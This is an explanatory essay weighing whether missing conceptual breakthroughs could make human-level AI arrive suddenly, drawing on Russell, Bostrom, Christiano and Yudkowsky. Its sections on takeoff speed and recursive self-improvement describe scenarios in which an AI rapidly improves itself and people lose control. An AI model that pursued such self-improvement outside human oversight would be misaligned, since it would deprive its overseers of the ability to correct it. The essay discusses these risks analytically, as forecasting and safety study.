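# The expectation that a few conceptual breakthroughs would bring human-level AI suddenly

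## What "breakthrough" and "sudden" mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the field officially began at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, its long-term aim has been a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Researchers have never agreed on what stands in the way. Some think the field needs faster computers, more data and more engineers, and that progress depends on funding. Others think a few key ideas are missing. If the second group is right, spending alone will not produce such a machine, nobody can predict when it will arrive, and it might arrive with little warning once somebody finds those ideas.

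Two widely read books took up that possibility before chatbots such as ChatGPT made AI widely familiar. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the time, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written a well-known AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Both books are mainly about the danger that people would lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Speed matters because a society can do less to prepare in a month than in thirty years.

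When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, programs could beat the best human players at chess, checkers, backgammon and Scrabble, and IBM's Watson had defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Phone assistants answered simple questions, and machine translation was imperfect but usable. Nearly all of these systems were narrow, in the sense that a chess program could only play chess. Common sense and understanding ordinary language had proved so hard that many researchers thought solving them would be about as difficult as building human-level AI. Go programs played at the level of a very strong amateur, and Bostrom estimated that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

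AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat a former world champion at Go in 2016 and the reigning one in 2017. Russell recalls that some experts had not expected this before 2097. By 2019, training large neural networks had also transformed speech recognition, translation and object recognition in pictures. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, had learned within a day to easily beat the best existing programs at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it worked only for two-player games with known rules and no hidden information. Voice assistants still relied largely on canned responses, and one might take "Call me an ambulance" as a request to change the user's name. No system could read a shelf of books and reason about their contents, and most robots could not pick up most objects.

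### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly every intellectual task about as well as a capable person, though some definitions are a little stricter or looser. In the expert surveys that Bostrom cites, a machine only had to be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell requires a general-purpose system to quickly *learn* to do well at any task that people can do well. A machine could meet the surveys' standard years before it met Russell's.

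The popular term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has become nearly useless for settling arguments. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its Astra model. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term now conflates how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the first large language models could do many things but not very well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to those early models because they were general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, denies that even today's far stronger systems qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine would not need the whole internet to learn.

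A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In the essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) required it to surpass them "in every significant cognitive domain", so a program that only beats grandmasters at chess does not qualify.

Machine abilities are very uneven, which complicates the question of suddenness. Russell observes that a search engine remembers superbly but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He concludes that no single moment will come at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". If human-level AI means competence at nearly everything, a machine qualifies only when its weakest abilities are good enough, and by then its strongest may have been superhuman for decades. This definition alone could therefore remove some of the distance between human-level AI and superintelligence, without any burst of progress.

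### Breakthroughs, engineering and scaling

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible something existing methods could not achieve even with more money, data or computing power. Russell's model case comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist staying in London, read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron enters a nucleus and releases further neutrons, which enter other nuclei and release more. Rutherford's scepticism was reasonable. Physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, and the process used more energy than it released.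 A laboratory a hundred times larger would have lost a hundred times as much energy. Szilard's idea removed the obstacle because the reaction would supply its own particles.

Scaling means improving a system by giving the same basic method more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more computing power. Computer chess is a fairly clean example. Bostrom notes that a special-purpose search algorithm played very strongly once it could run on the fast processors of the late twentieth century. The same kind of search had played worse on slower machines. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

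An engineering improvement makes a known method cheaper, faster or more reliable. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which can give it much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

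Other cases are hard to classify. Some people think extra computing power would have been wasted without the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, while others think the transformer is a more efficient way of doing what older networks would have done with more computing power.

Such disputes are hard to settle because computing power and insight can partly replace each other. Bostrom's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) gives the extreme case of AIXI, a mathematical scheme that already specifies a superintelligent agent. The only obstacle to running it is that it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power, so with unlimited computers no further idea would be necessary. "Breakthrough" therefore has to mean an idea that does what no *feasible* increase in resources would do, and what is feasible changes from decade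 to decade. The article also describes a route to human-level AI that would take very sophisticated technology but no new theory: slice and scan a human brain, map its connections, and run the map on a large computer.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Someone who expects human-level AI to arrive suddenly may mean a *short passage*, in which little time separates a machine clearly below human ability from one clearly above it. Bostrom uses this sense when he compares AI progress to a train that is unlikely to stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station".

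The word can also refer to a *discontinuity*, a step in a measured trend that is much larger than the earlier rate of progress would predict. A convenient unit for the size of such a step is years of progress at the earlier rate.

"Sudden" can also mean that nobody foresaw the arrival, whether or not it broke the trend. The Szilard story is mostly about this kind of *surprise*. Russell refuses to name a date partly because he considers breakthroughs unpredictable. He quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take from five to 500 years.

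An invented example shows that each can happen without the others. Suppose a capable person scores 100 on a test of general ability and the best experts score 110. The best machine's score has doubled every month for two years, reaching 80 in May and 160 in June. The machine has gone from below the capable person to far above the experts in one month. But June's doubling was the same as all the earlier ones, so anyone following the scores could have predicted when it would happen.

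Suppose instead that the score has risen by one point a year and has reached 40. A laboratory announces that next spring it will add a memory unit, which it has already tested, and in spring the score rises to 60. That is a discontinuity, with twenty years of progress in a day, but nobody is surprised. If the old rate then resumes, the machine will need another forty years to match a capable person and ten more to match the experts.

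A machine's score could also rise steadily, by two points a year, in a field so unfashionable that nobody tracks it. The score would take twenty years to go from 60 to 100 and five more to reach 110. If somebody then ran the test, the result would astonish the world, but only because nobody had been paying attention.

Whether an event surprised people and whether it broke a trend are separate questions that need different evidence. Old forecasts can show whether the event was a surprise but not whether it broke a trend, because forecasters often miss trends that are visible on a simple chart.

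### Missing ideas without a jump, and the reverse

The full expectation is that human-level AI depends on a few missing ideas and that finding them would cause a sudden jump in AI capability. A person can believe either claim without the other.

A researcher might think that four ideas are missing and still expect slow progress, because the ideas could come in different decades, and each could be clumsy at first and need years of engineering. Even Szilard's idea did not immediately produce a reactor. He filed a secret patent for one the year after his walk, and the first patent for a nuclear weapon dates from 1939. Russell shows some of this caution. He writes that superintelligent AI in some form could arrive quite suddenly if only one idea were missing, but he was fairly confident that several were, and that this left some breathing space.

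Another researcher might think that a breakthrough would cause a sudden jump, but that human-level AI doesn't require one. This researcher expects developers to reach the human level by scaling existing methods, but accepts that a much better method, if someone happened to find one, would get far more out of the computers already in data centres.

The two claims can be criticized separately. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of the transition, one participant accepted that a key insight might come last, when everything else was in place, but objected that this "seems to rarely happen at a large scale". The participant added that the same argument would apply to any project, since nothing in it is specific to intelligence. This is a fair objection to the sudden jump, but it gives no reason to doubt that ideas are missing.

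Bostrom committed to neither claim. In his 2014 article, he wrote only that "perhaps" a few more basic principles remained to be discovered. In the 2009 essay, he left open whether the step from human level to superintelligence would be abrupt or gradual, though he expected it to be quick compared with the progress leading up to it.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence since the two books concerns language models, which are neural networks trained on text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. Programmers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for it. Whenever its output is wrong, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

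The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Given "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the original continues with "tea", the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "tea" slightly more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers repeat this across billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Knowing some chemistry, for example, helps it continue a chemistry textbook correctly. Scaling pretraining means using more text, a larger network and more computing power without changing the method.

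The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, and after that by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. The reward may come from human judgements of which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code to see whether it works.

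Automatic rewards are central to reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training immediately answers "sugar cube", then invents reasons why sugar fits. A reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with each clue and settles on the coffee bean. This takes more computing power per question, so developers can now use computing power both to train a model and to let it work longer when somebody uses it.

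An agent is a model inside software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a program that runs code. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. An agent repairing a faulty program might read the files, change a line, run the tests, find a new error and try again, repeatedly. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever it works out lasts only as long as the text in front of it, unless the software saves notes or the developers train the model again.

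## Russell's argument in Human Compatible

Russell finished *Human Compatible* before anybody had built agents of this kind, and he did not think that larger versions of the systems he knew would reach the human level. In the third chapter, mostly between pages 76 and 93, he argues that more money, data and computing power will not produce human-level AI because the field lacks certain ideas. He says researchers can already name most of the problems those ideas have to solve, but nobody can predict when the solutions will come. Because several ideas are missing, he thinks people probably have some time to prepare.

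### McCarthy's Einsteins

John McCarthy made the argument in 1972, long before the book. He thought that human-level AI would take at least one stroke of genius. If one was enough, he reasoned, the rest of the work might take only a few years, but the field might equally need a long series of discoveries. Researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, so he gave only a range of five to five hundred years.

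McCarthy gave the same range in the 1977 interview that Russell quotes on page 77. He said of his Einsteins and his share of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, that "you want the Einsteins first", meaning that money and engineers would help only once somebody had the ideas. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed decades of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found a 1978 article in which McCarthy applied the range to household robots. By 1981 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, was repeating the range as "four to 400 years".

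Russell also considers ideas more important than money, but he is much surer which problems those ideas must solve. McCarthy's range was so wide because he could not list the problems. Russell discusses four, and his confidence that people have time depends on that list.

### Why money and computers are not enough

Some futurists draw charts that project the growth of computing power and mark the years in which computers will overtake the brain of an insect, a mouse and a person. On page 78, Russell calls these charts meaningless, because a faster machine only gives the wrong answer sooner. He then imagines AI's leading experts working as a single team, with unlimited resources, to build a human-level system from the best existing ideas, and predicts that they would fail. Their system would not understand what was going on around it, foresee the results of its actions or grasp what people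 wanted, so it would do "ridiculously stupid things".

Russell's remark about wrong answers is a good reply to anyone who thinks fast hardware is enough whatever program it runs, but a poor reply to someone who wants to scale a learning system. Training a larger network on more data produces different weights, and so in effect a different program, whose answers may be better.

Russell argues more directly against scaling on page 83. He denies that a big network with enough data could get from raw observations to modern physics, because the only plausible route he knows of is the one scientists took, in which each generation built on the knowledge of the last. This is persuasive for a network that starts from raw observations. But scientists wrote down their findings and theories, as Russell says on the same page, and a network that learns from text starts with what they wrote.

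In February 2020, Russell told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, that he had no doubt researchers would have to solve some major open problems before the technology of the day could improve enough to surpass human intelligence.

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's own research centre, disagreed. He wrote in a 2019 review that he could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI, without the breakthroughs Russell describes, and he thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly betting on this. Shah's side can accept that a human-level machine needs every ability Russell mentions. The disagreement is over whether each ability needs a new idea or whether some would come with more training. One of Russell's own observations favours Shah. On page 86, he finds it intriguing that deep networks, using very simple learning algorithms, usually discover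 useful features such as eyes, legs and stripes for themselves, and he admits that nobody fully understood how.

### The four problems

Russell argues that researchers can learn which problems remain by working out how the imagined team's system would fail, and he describes four such problems on pages 79 to 92. A machine must understand language well enough to gain knowledge by reading, which already takes a good deal of common sense. It must learn cumulatively, inventing concepts and theories and using them to learn more. It must discover abstract actions, such as "buy a plane ticket", that each stand for many smaller steps, so that it can plan months ahead without considering every movement of a finger. And it must manage its own mental activity, using its computing time for the thoughts most likely to improve its decisions.

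Russell did not expect all four breakthroughs to come at the same pace. On page 84 he writes that machines are "a very long way" from matching the cumulative learning of the scientific community, or even of ordinary people in their own lifetimes. He considers discovering actions the most important step towards human-level AI, but says on page 90 that it could happen at any moment if somebody put existing ideas together in the right way. For language, he suspects on page 81 that there may be no single breakthrough. Better ways of representing facts and handling uncertainty might eventually let a machine learn more from each text than it got wrong in the last, which sounds more like years of engineering than a sudden insight like the one Szilard had on his walk.

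In interviews from around the time of the book, Russell varied the number of problems and how he described them. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he names the same four in a different order and again calls one of them the most important, but he describes it as reasoning and planning over long time scales. He proposes the discovery of abstract actions as the way to achieve this.

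He gave Woodson three open questions: how to combine knowledge with learning, how to make decisions over long periods, and how to build concepts on top of other concepts. He did not include managing mental activity. He mentioned language separately, as something he expected researchers to work out, imperfectly, during the 2020s.

In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview released early in the Covid pandemic, Russell told the physicist Sean Carroll that human-level AI was about half a dozen major breakthroughs away, more than the four in the book. He named only one of them, the discovery of abstract actions. Every version of his list includes planning over long periods. The total seems to have been a rough impression, and nothing in the book depends on there being exactly four.

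### Dates and thresholds

On pages 76 and 77 Russell gives three reasons for refusing to name a date for superintelligent AI. One is that earlier predictions went badly wrong. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and in 1967 Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation.

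Muehlhauser, whom Russell credits with tracing these quotations, thinks people often exaggerate how bold Simon was. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. This does not fully show that his forecast was modest, because people can have a comparative advantage at jobs that machines could also do. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 42 per cent of whom thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. The survey is a better corrective because it shows that a large part of the field was more cautious than the most famous forecasters, whose predictions were far too early.

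Russell also argued that machine abilities are uneven, so there is no clear threshold to cross. He expected that superhuman systems for general knowledge, biomedical research, skilled robotic work and corporate planning would all come well before a completely general superintelligence, and would begin to raise many of the same problems. He therefore did not expect one invention to turn weak machines into superhuman ones overnight.

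Russell's remaining reason is that breakthroughs are unpredictable. He told getAbstract that they "can happen overnight", again citing Szilard's chain reaction. But Szilard's reactor did not follow overnight, and Russell does not explain why a working AI system would follow a conceptual breakthrough that quickly.

In a comment below his review, Rohin suggests why breakthroughs could bring human-level AI suddenly. He describes a picture of AI that he says the book inspired but did not propose, in which the breakthroughs are better algorithms for planning and causal reasoning. These algorithms would let a machine cope with the enormous number of things that could happen in the real world, using little computing power. The machine could then run on computers that people already owned, so it could arrive abruptly. He adds that progress could still be continuous if the algorithms improved gradually.

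Russell was reluctant to give a date, but at a 2015 meeting of the World Economic Forum he said that, barring catastrophes, superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Although he was speaking off the record, a newspaper published a warning about sociopathic robots within two hours. In the book he gives his timeline as "say, eighty years", which would be close to 2100, and calls it considerably more conservative than the typical researcher's. Surveys at the time put human-level AI around the middle of the century. He also told Carroll that he expected it nearer the end of the century.

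Russell's figure of eighty years is hard to reconcile with the claim that breakthroughs are unpredictable. If someone could have any of the ideas tomorrow, human-level AI could arrive soon, and Russell accepts this when he advises people to prepare for rapid progress. His case for breathing space on page 78 is only as strong as his reasons for thinking that his estimate of how many ideas are missing is roughly right and that they have to come separately.

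### Is the list nearly complete?

Russell writes that after researchers solve the four problems he describes, there may be more, "but not very many more". On pages 92 and 93, he imagines a machine that combines everything researchers know with solutions to all four. It would absorb vast quantities of information, improve its model of the world, discover new concepts and actions, and plan effectively over longer and longer periods. It is not obvious to him that anything else of great significance is missing, but he admits that the only way to be sure is to build the machine and see. He similarly told Carroll that even after all the breakthroughs the systems might not work, because of something nobody had thought of, but that researchers would by then be "pretty close".

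A list of known faults is weak evidence that few others exist, because some faults stay hidden until somebody repairs the first ones. A mechanic who finds a flat battery and an empty tank in a car that will not start cannot tell whether the brakes work until the car moves. Similarly, if a system cannot plan a week ahead, nobody can observe what would go wrong in the tenth month of a plan.

The imagined machine does not help much, because Russell describes the missing pieces by what they would achieve. His machine plans effectively over long periods because he assumes that somebody has solved that problem. Naming an ability also does not show how many ideas it requires. Cumulative learning might take ten separate insights or only ideas that researchers already had.

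Russell's first chapter contains a good reason for caution. On page 4 he quotes the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The first two goals are close to the first two problems on Russell's list. Researchers had many new ideas in the 63 years between the workshop and the book, but both problems remained unsolved. A list of missing abilities can evidently look as short at the start of the work as it does decades later.

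Human-level AI would probably need at least the abilities on Russell's list. A machine that could not learn from what it read, or plan beyond the next few minutes, would not be at the human level. Russell gives good reasons to think that AI lacked these abilities in 2019, but much weaker reasons to think that it lacked little else.

### Could one solution supply the others?

Russell presents the four problems separately, but his descriptions suggest that they overlap. He writes that a machine that really understood language could quickly acquire vast quantities of human knowledge, and so bypass tens of thousands of years of learning (page 79). That knowledge would include many abstract actions and many of the concepts that cumulative learning is supposed to produce. People can treat buying a plane ticket as a single step because their language and culture already supply it (page 87). Russell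 went further when speaking with Carroll, saying that in some sense the intelligence is not really in the individual but in what people inherit from their culture.

Russell also wants machines to invent *new* abstract actions, and on page 90 he hopes for robots that discover useful actions that no human language has a name for. Reading would not teach a machine to do this. But human-level AI only has to match a capable person, and most people invent few such actions in their lives. A machine that had learned the existing abstract actions from books, and could use them properly, might plan about as well as most people do.

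Overlap can also slow progress. Russell points out on page 81 that reading takes knowledge and that knowledge comes largely from reading, so a machine weak in both may be unable to start on either.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for the breathing space. Suppose each missing idea has a one-in-five chance of being found within the next five years. If only one is missing, the chance that the field will have everything it needs by then is one in five. If four are missing and the searches are independent, the chance is one in 625. If solving language would also supply two of the other ideas, only two searches remain, and the chance rises to one in 25.

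The protection that comes from needing several ideas also shrinks as researchers find them. Once they have found three of the four, the chance of finding the last within five years is one in five, the same as if only one had ever been missing. Needing several ideas can therefore delay human-level AI for decades without making its arrival more gradual.

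## Bostrom's last key insight

Russell's breathing space lasts only while several ideas are missing, and Bostrom considers what could happen when only one is left. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (pages 62 to 77), he asks how long a machine would take to get from the human level to far above it. He treats this separately from when machines will first reach the human level, because a person can consistently expect that to take a very long time and the rest to happen very quickly.

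### Effort divided by difficulty

On page 65 Bostrom writes the speed of the climb as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is for a given amount of effort to improve the system. Bostrom has no units for either and calls the formula "merely qualitative", but invented units can illustrate how it works.

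Suppose a capable person scores 100 on some scale of general ability, and a machine has just reached the same score. Its developers put in 20 units of effort a month and each further point takes 10 units, so the machine gains two points a month and needs a little over four years to reach 200. If each point took only half a unit, the machine would gain 40 points a month and reach 200 in two and a half months. Twenty times the effort at 10 units per point would have the same effect, but a new idea could reduce the effort needed per point much faster than a laboratory could hire twenty times as many good researchers.

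The formula cannot show that the difficulty will ever fall like this. The notes in *Superintelligence 6* treat the formula as true by definition, and Bostrom explains that one would calculate a system's recalcitrance from the effort spent and the resulting improvement. The formula is useful for sorting arguments, because any reason to expect rapid improvement must be a reason to expect either more effort or less difficulty.

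Progress often gets harder, since people tend to make the easiest improvements first. But Bostrom compares some projects to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom calls the climb a takeoff. It begins when a machine matches a typical adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014, and ends when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

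A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties and train new kinds of experts. In a moderate one, they could do little more than adapt existing institutions. In a fast one, people would depend on preparations they had already made, and might not notice anything unusual until it was too late.

Bostrom thinks a takeoff would probably be fast or moderate, though he does not rule out a slow one. He admits that nothing in human history has changed the world so much in so little time. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia.

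### The leapfrog

Bostrom describes the last key insight on page 69, as one situation in which recalcitrance could be extremely low. In it, programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except one idea, which takes a long time to find. When somebody finds it, the AI might leap from below the human level to radically above it "without even touching the intermediary rungs".

In the invented units, the machine might be stuck at 60. Its developers still put in 20 units of effort a month, but each point takes 200 units, so the machine gains a tenth of a point a month. At that rate it would match a capable person in 33 years. Then somebody has the missing idea, and each point takes only a fifth of a unit. The machine now gains 100 points a month, so it passes the capable person after 12 days and reaches 160 by the end of the month.

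Bostrom also doubts that people would see this coming. If researchers were trying to copy the human brain in a computer, success with an insect's brain would help them judge how much work remained. AI may have no such milestone. On page 68 he writes that the search could seem lost in dense jungle until an unexpected breakthrough reveals the finishing line a few steps away. But researchers with ten ideas still to find would also seem lost, so a long period without progress is no evidence that only one idea is missing.

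Bostrom offers all this as a possibility and does not assign the leapfrog a probability. In the preface he writes that his argument does not depend on a big breakthrough being near, and that nobody can predict with any precision when one might come. On page 70 he concludes only that improving the algorithms of the first human-level AI would be easy in at least some possible circumstances, and that the actual difficulty is hard to predict.

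### Jumps that need no new idea

Bostrom discusses two other cases alongside the leapfrog. In one, an AI has a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and it performs as well as the better of the two. Suppose the specialised techniques always score 50, while the general reasoner starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. The whole system scores 50 for the first four months and seems to make no progress. It then gains 10 points a month, although the developers have had no new ideas and are working no harder. Anyone who had tested the general reasoner separately could have predicted the change.

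In the other case, people misjudge machines. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they treat the two as the ends of the scale. An AI could pass the levels of a mouse and a chimpanzee and still look stupid because it could not speak fluently or write scientific papers. It might then cross the whole human range in about a month. But the crossing could take longer even if the range is narrow. If the AI took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, and the human range were a tenth as wide, crossing it at the same speed would take a year.

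A participant in *Superintelligence 6* correctly objected that both cases explain only how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, and give no reason for recalcitrance to be low. The misjudged machine surprises people without any break in the trend. The two-part machine's score does suddenly start to rise, but only because the test did not measure the part that had been improving. Of the three cases, only the one with the last key insight would make the machine itself easier to improve.

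In recursive self-improvement, an AI makes itself more capable, uses the extra ability to improve itself further, and so on. This increases the effort in Bostrom's fraction, while an insight reduces the difficulty. In Bostrom's example, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while people do most of the work. At what he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and about 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. The example assumes that the system keeps getting easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent.

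If improvement gets harder instead, the explosion may never happen. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calculates what happens when recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence. A system that has doubled its intelligence can put in twice the effort, but each further point takes twice as much, so it gains points no faster than before. Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance on page 66, although Benthall says he never considers it, and argues on page 73 that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided effort grew quickly enough. The calculation still shows that self-improvement does not guarantee rapid gains in intelligence.

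Self-improvement does not have to begin with a breakthrough either. The philosopher Thorstad describes a hypothesis in which artificial agents first gain the ability to improve their own intelligence. They might gain it from one insight or from forty years of small advances. The feedback from self-improvement also does not have to break a trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that each step would be only a little faster than the one before, although the result could soon look much like a jump to people living through it. The two routes could also combine, if one insight made a machine good enough at AI research to start improving itself.

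### Overhangs and the height of the jump

The jump would begin when the insight was found, and its size would depend on the resources the new method could use immediately. An overhang is a stock of such resources that earlier methods left unused.

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new program could use. Bostrom estimates that if the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. The developers could then run thousands of copies, or perhaps run the program much faster. Bostrom is less sure that more computing power would improve the quality of its thinking. If the program needed a supercomputer from the start, expanding it would be far more expensive. Rohin Shah's scenario, in which efficient planning algorithms run on computers people already own, involves this kind of overhang.

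A content overhang consists of knowledge that people have already written down. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked with 500 million web pages. The machine thinks much faster than an adult and has a better memory, but it knows much less, so it might be roughly at the human level. Within a few weeks it reads the whole Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent, without any improvement to its algorithms.

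Bostrom mentions a third kind, a stock of ready-made improvements to algorithms, but considers it less likely.

Without an overhang, the last insight would cause a much smaller jump. If the new program had already read everything and needed every computer its developers could afford, it might reach human level and stay near it until somebody built more computers or had another insight.

### When one missing part holds back the rest

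The size of the jump also depends on how a machine's abilities combine. Suppose a hypothetical machine has four parts, three scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its overall ability is the product of the scores, so that one weak part greatly lowers the result, it comes to 0.07. Raising the weak part to 0.9 lifts overall ability to 0.66, nine times as high. If overall ability is the average of the scores, the same improvement lifts it only from 0.70 to 0.90.

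Even the product rises gradually if the weak part improves in steps:

| Score of the weak part | Ability as a product | Ability as an average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

A large jump can therefore happen only if the other parts are of little use without the missing one and the missing one works well almost as soon as somebody invents it.

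Nuclear weapons come close to a product of their components. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of a Manhattan Project that could enrich uranium but could not calculate how to make the bomb implode, which would have left it with only some mostly useless metal. Computer graphics is more like an average, because films were worth showing even without shadows. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes how, in the 1980s and 1990s, the films at an annual graphics conference always included some important component that had been missing the year before, such as shadows or diffuse lighting.

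To leap over the human level, a machine would need some parts that were already superhuman. Suppose a capable person scores 1 on every part, and overall ability is again the product. A machine that scores 2 on three parts and 0.05 on the fourth has an overall ability of 0.4, less than half the person's. If somebody brings the fourth part up to 1, the machine's ability becomes 8. It skips the human level because three of its parts had passed that level years earlier, while the fourth kept its overall ability low. Machine abilities are uneven enough to make this possible.

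The same arithmetic applies to Russell's list. If the first machine had two parts at 0.1 instead of one, its ability would be 0.008. Repairing one would raise it to 0.07, and then repairing the other would raise it to 0.66. Each repair would multiply ability by nine, but on an ordinary chart only the second would look like a breakthrough.

### One last idea among many

Bostrom's last key insight might be the last of fifty ideas that researchers need, so his scenario does not require one insight to produce human-level AI *by itself*. There is good reason to doubt that one could, since human intelligence may seem too complicated to depend on a single idea and AI advanced mostly by small steps for decades. The complexity of intelligence is a stronger reason to doubt that the final step would be large. If a machine already contains 49 useful ideas, the fiftieth may add only a little, or the developers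 may find a clumsy way to do without it.

*Superintelligence 6* objects that the argument would fit any project. To answer this, Bostrom's defenders need a reason to think that intelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than like computer graphics. Yudkowsky offers one from human evolution in a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. He argues that people are far more capable than chimpanzees even though the two share 95 per cent of their DNA, which weakly suggests a threshold. General intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

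### Christiano's objections

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that progress will be gradual because it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. Somebody should therefore build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI before anybody builds the real one, and that version would already transform the world. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though he does not mean one that takes decades. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be very rapid change by Bostrom's standards.

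The ideas that Christiano rejects are known by two names. In the *secret sauce for intelligence* view, the final piece will be a big breakthrough. In the *missing gear for intelligence* view, the final piece could be small and still cause a jump, as an engine may not run until a minor missing part is added. Bostrom's "key insight" is closer to the secret sauce, but his argument would work with either, since it needs only a piece whose absence holds everything else back. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows for a dozen different factors that could be the missing piece.

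Christiano answers the secret sauce argument by saying that technologies have not usually developed this way, and that key insights have mattered relatively little in earlier AI applications. He also argues that if some ingredient let AI learn almost anything, developers would want it enough to accept a slow or expensive machine. The ingredient would then first appear in a weak system and improve from there. In the example above, the weak part would rise through 0.3 and 0.5 because people were already using it.

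Christiano explains the chimpanzees in a similar way. Evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, so their uselessness does not show that a slightly worse human mind would be useless. AI developers do try to make their systems useful at every stage. He says he does not yet see why understanding should suddenly "click", as the missing gear argument claims, and is unsure whether the argument has any merit.

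Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He denies that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95 per cent of the final system's ability. He says AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. An hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, physicists had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one, and it produced very little power. He also thinks Christiano misses the lesson of evolution, which is that small changes can have enormous effects. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain produced a mind that had developed for chipping handaxes and could also design spaceships.

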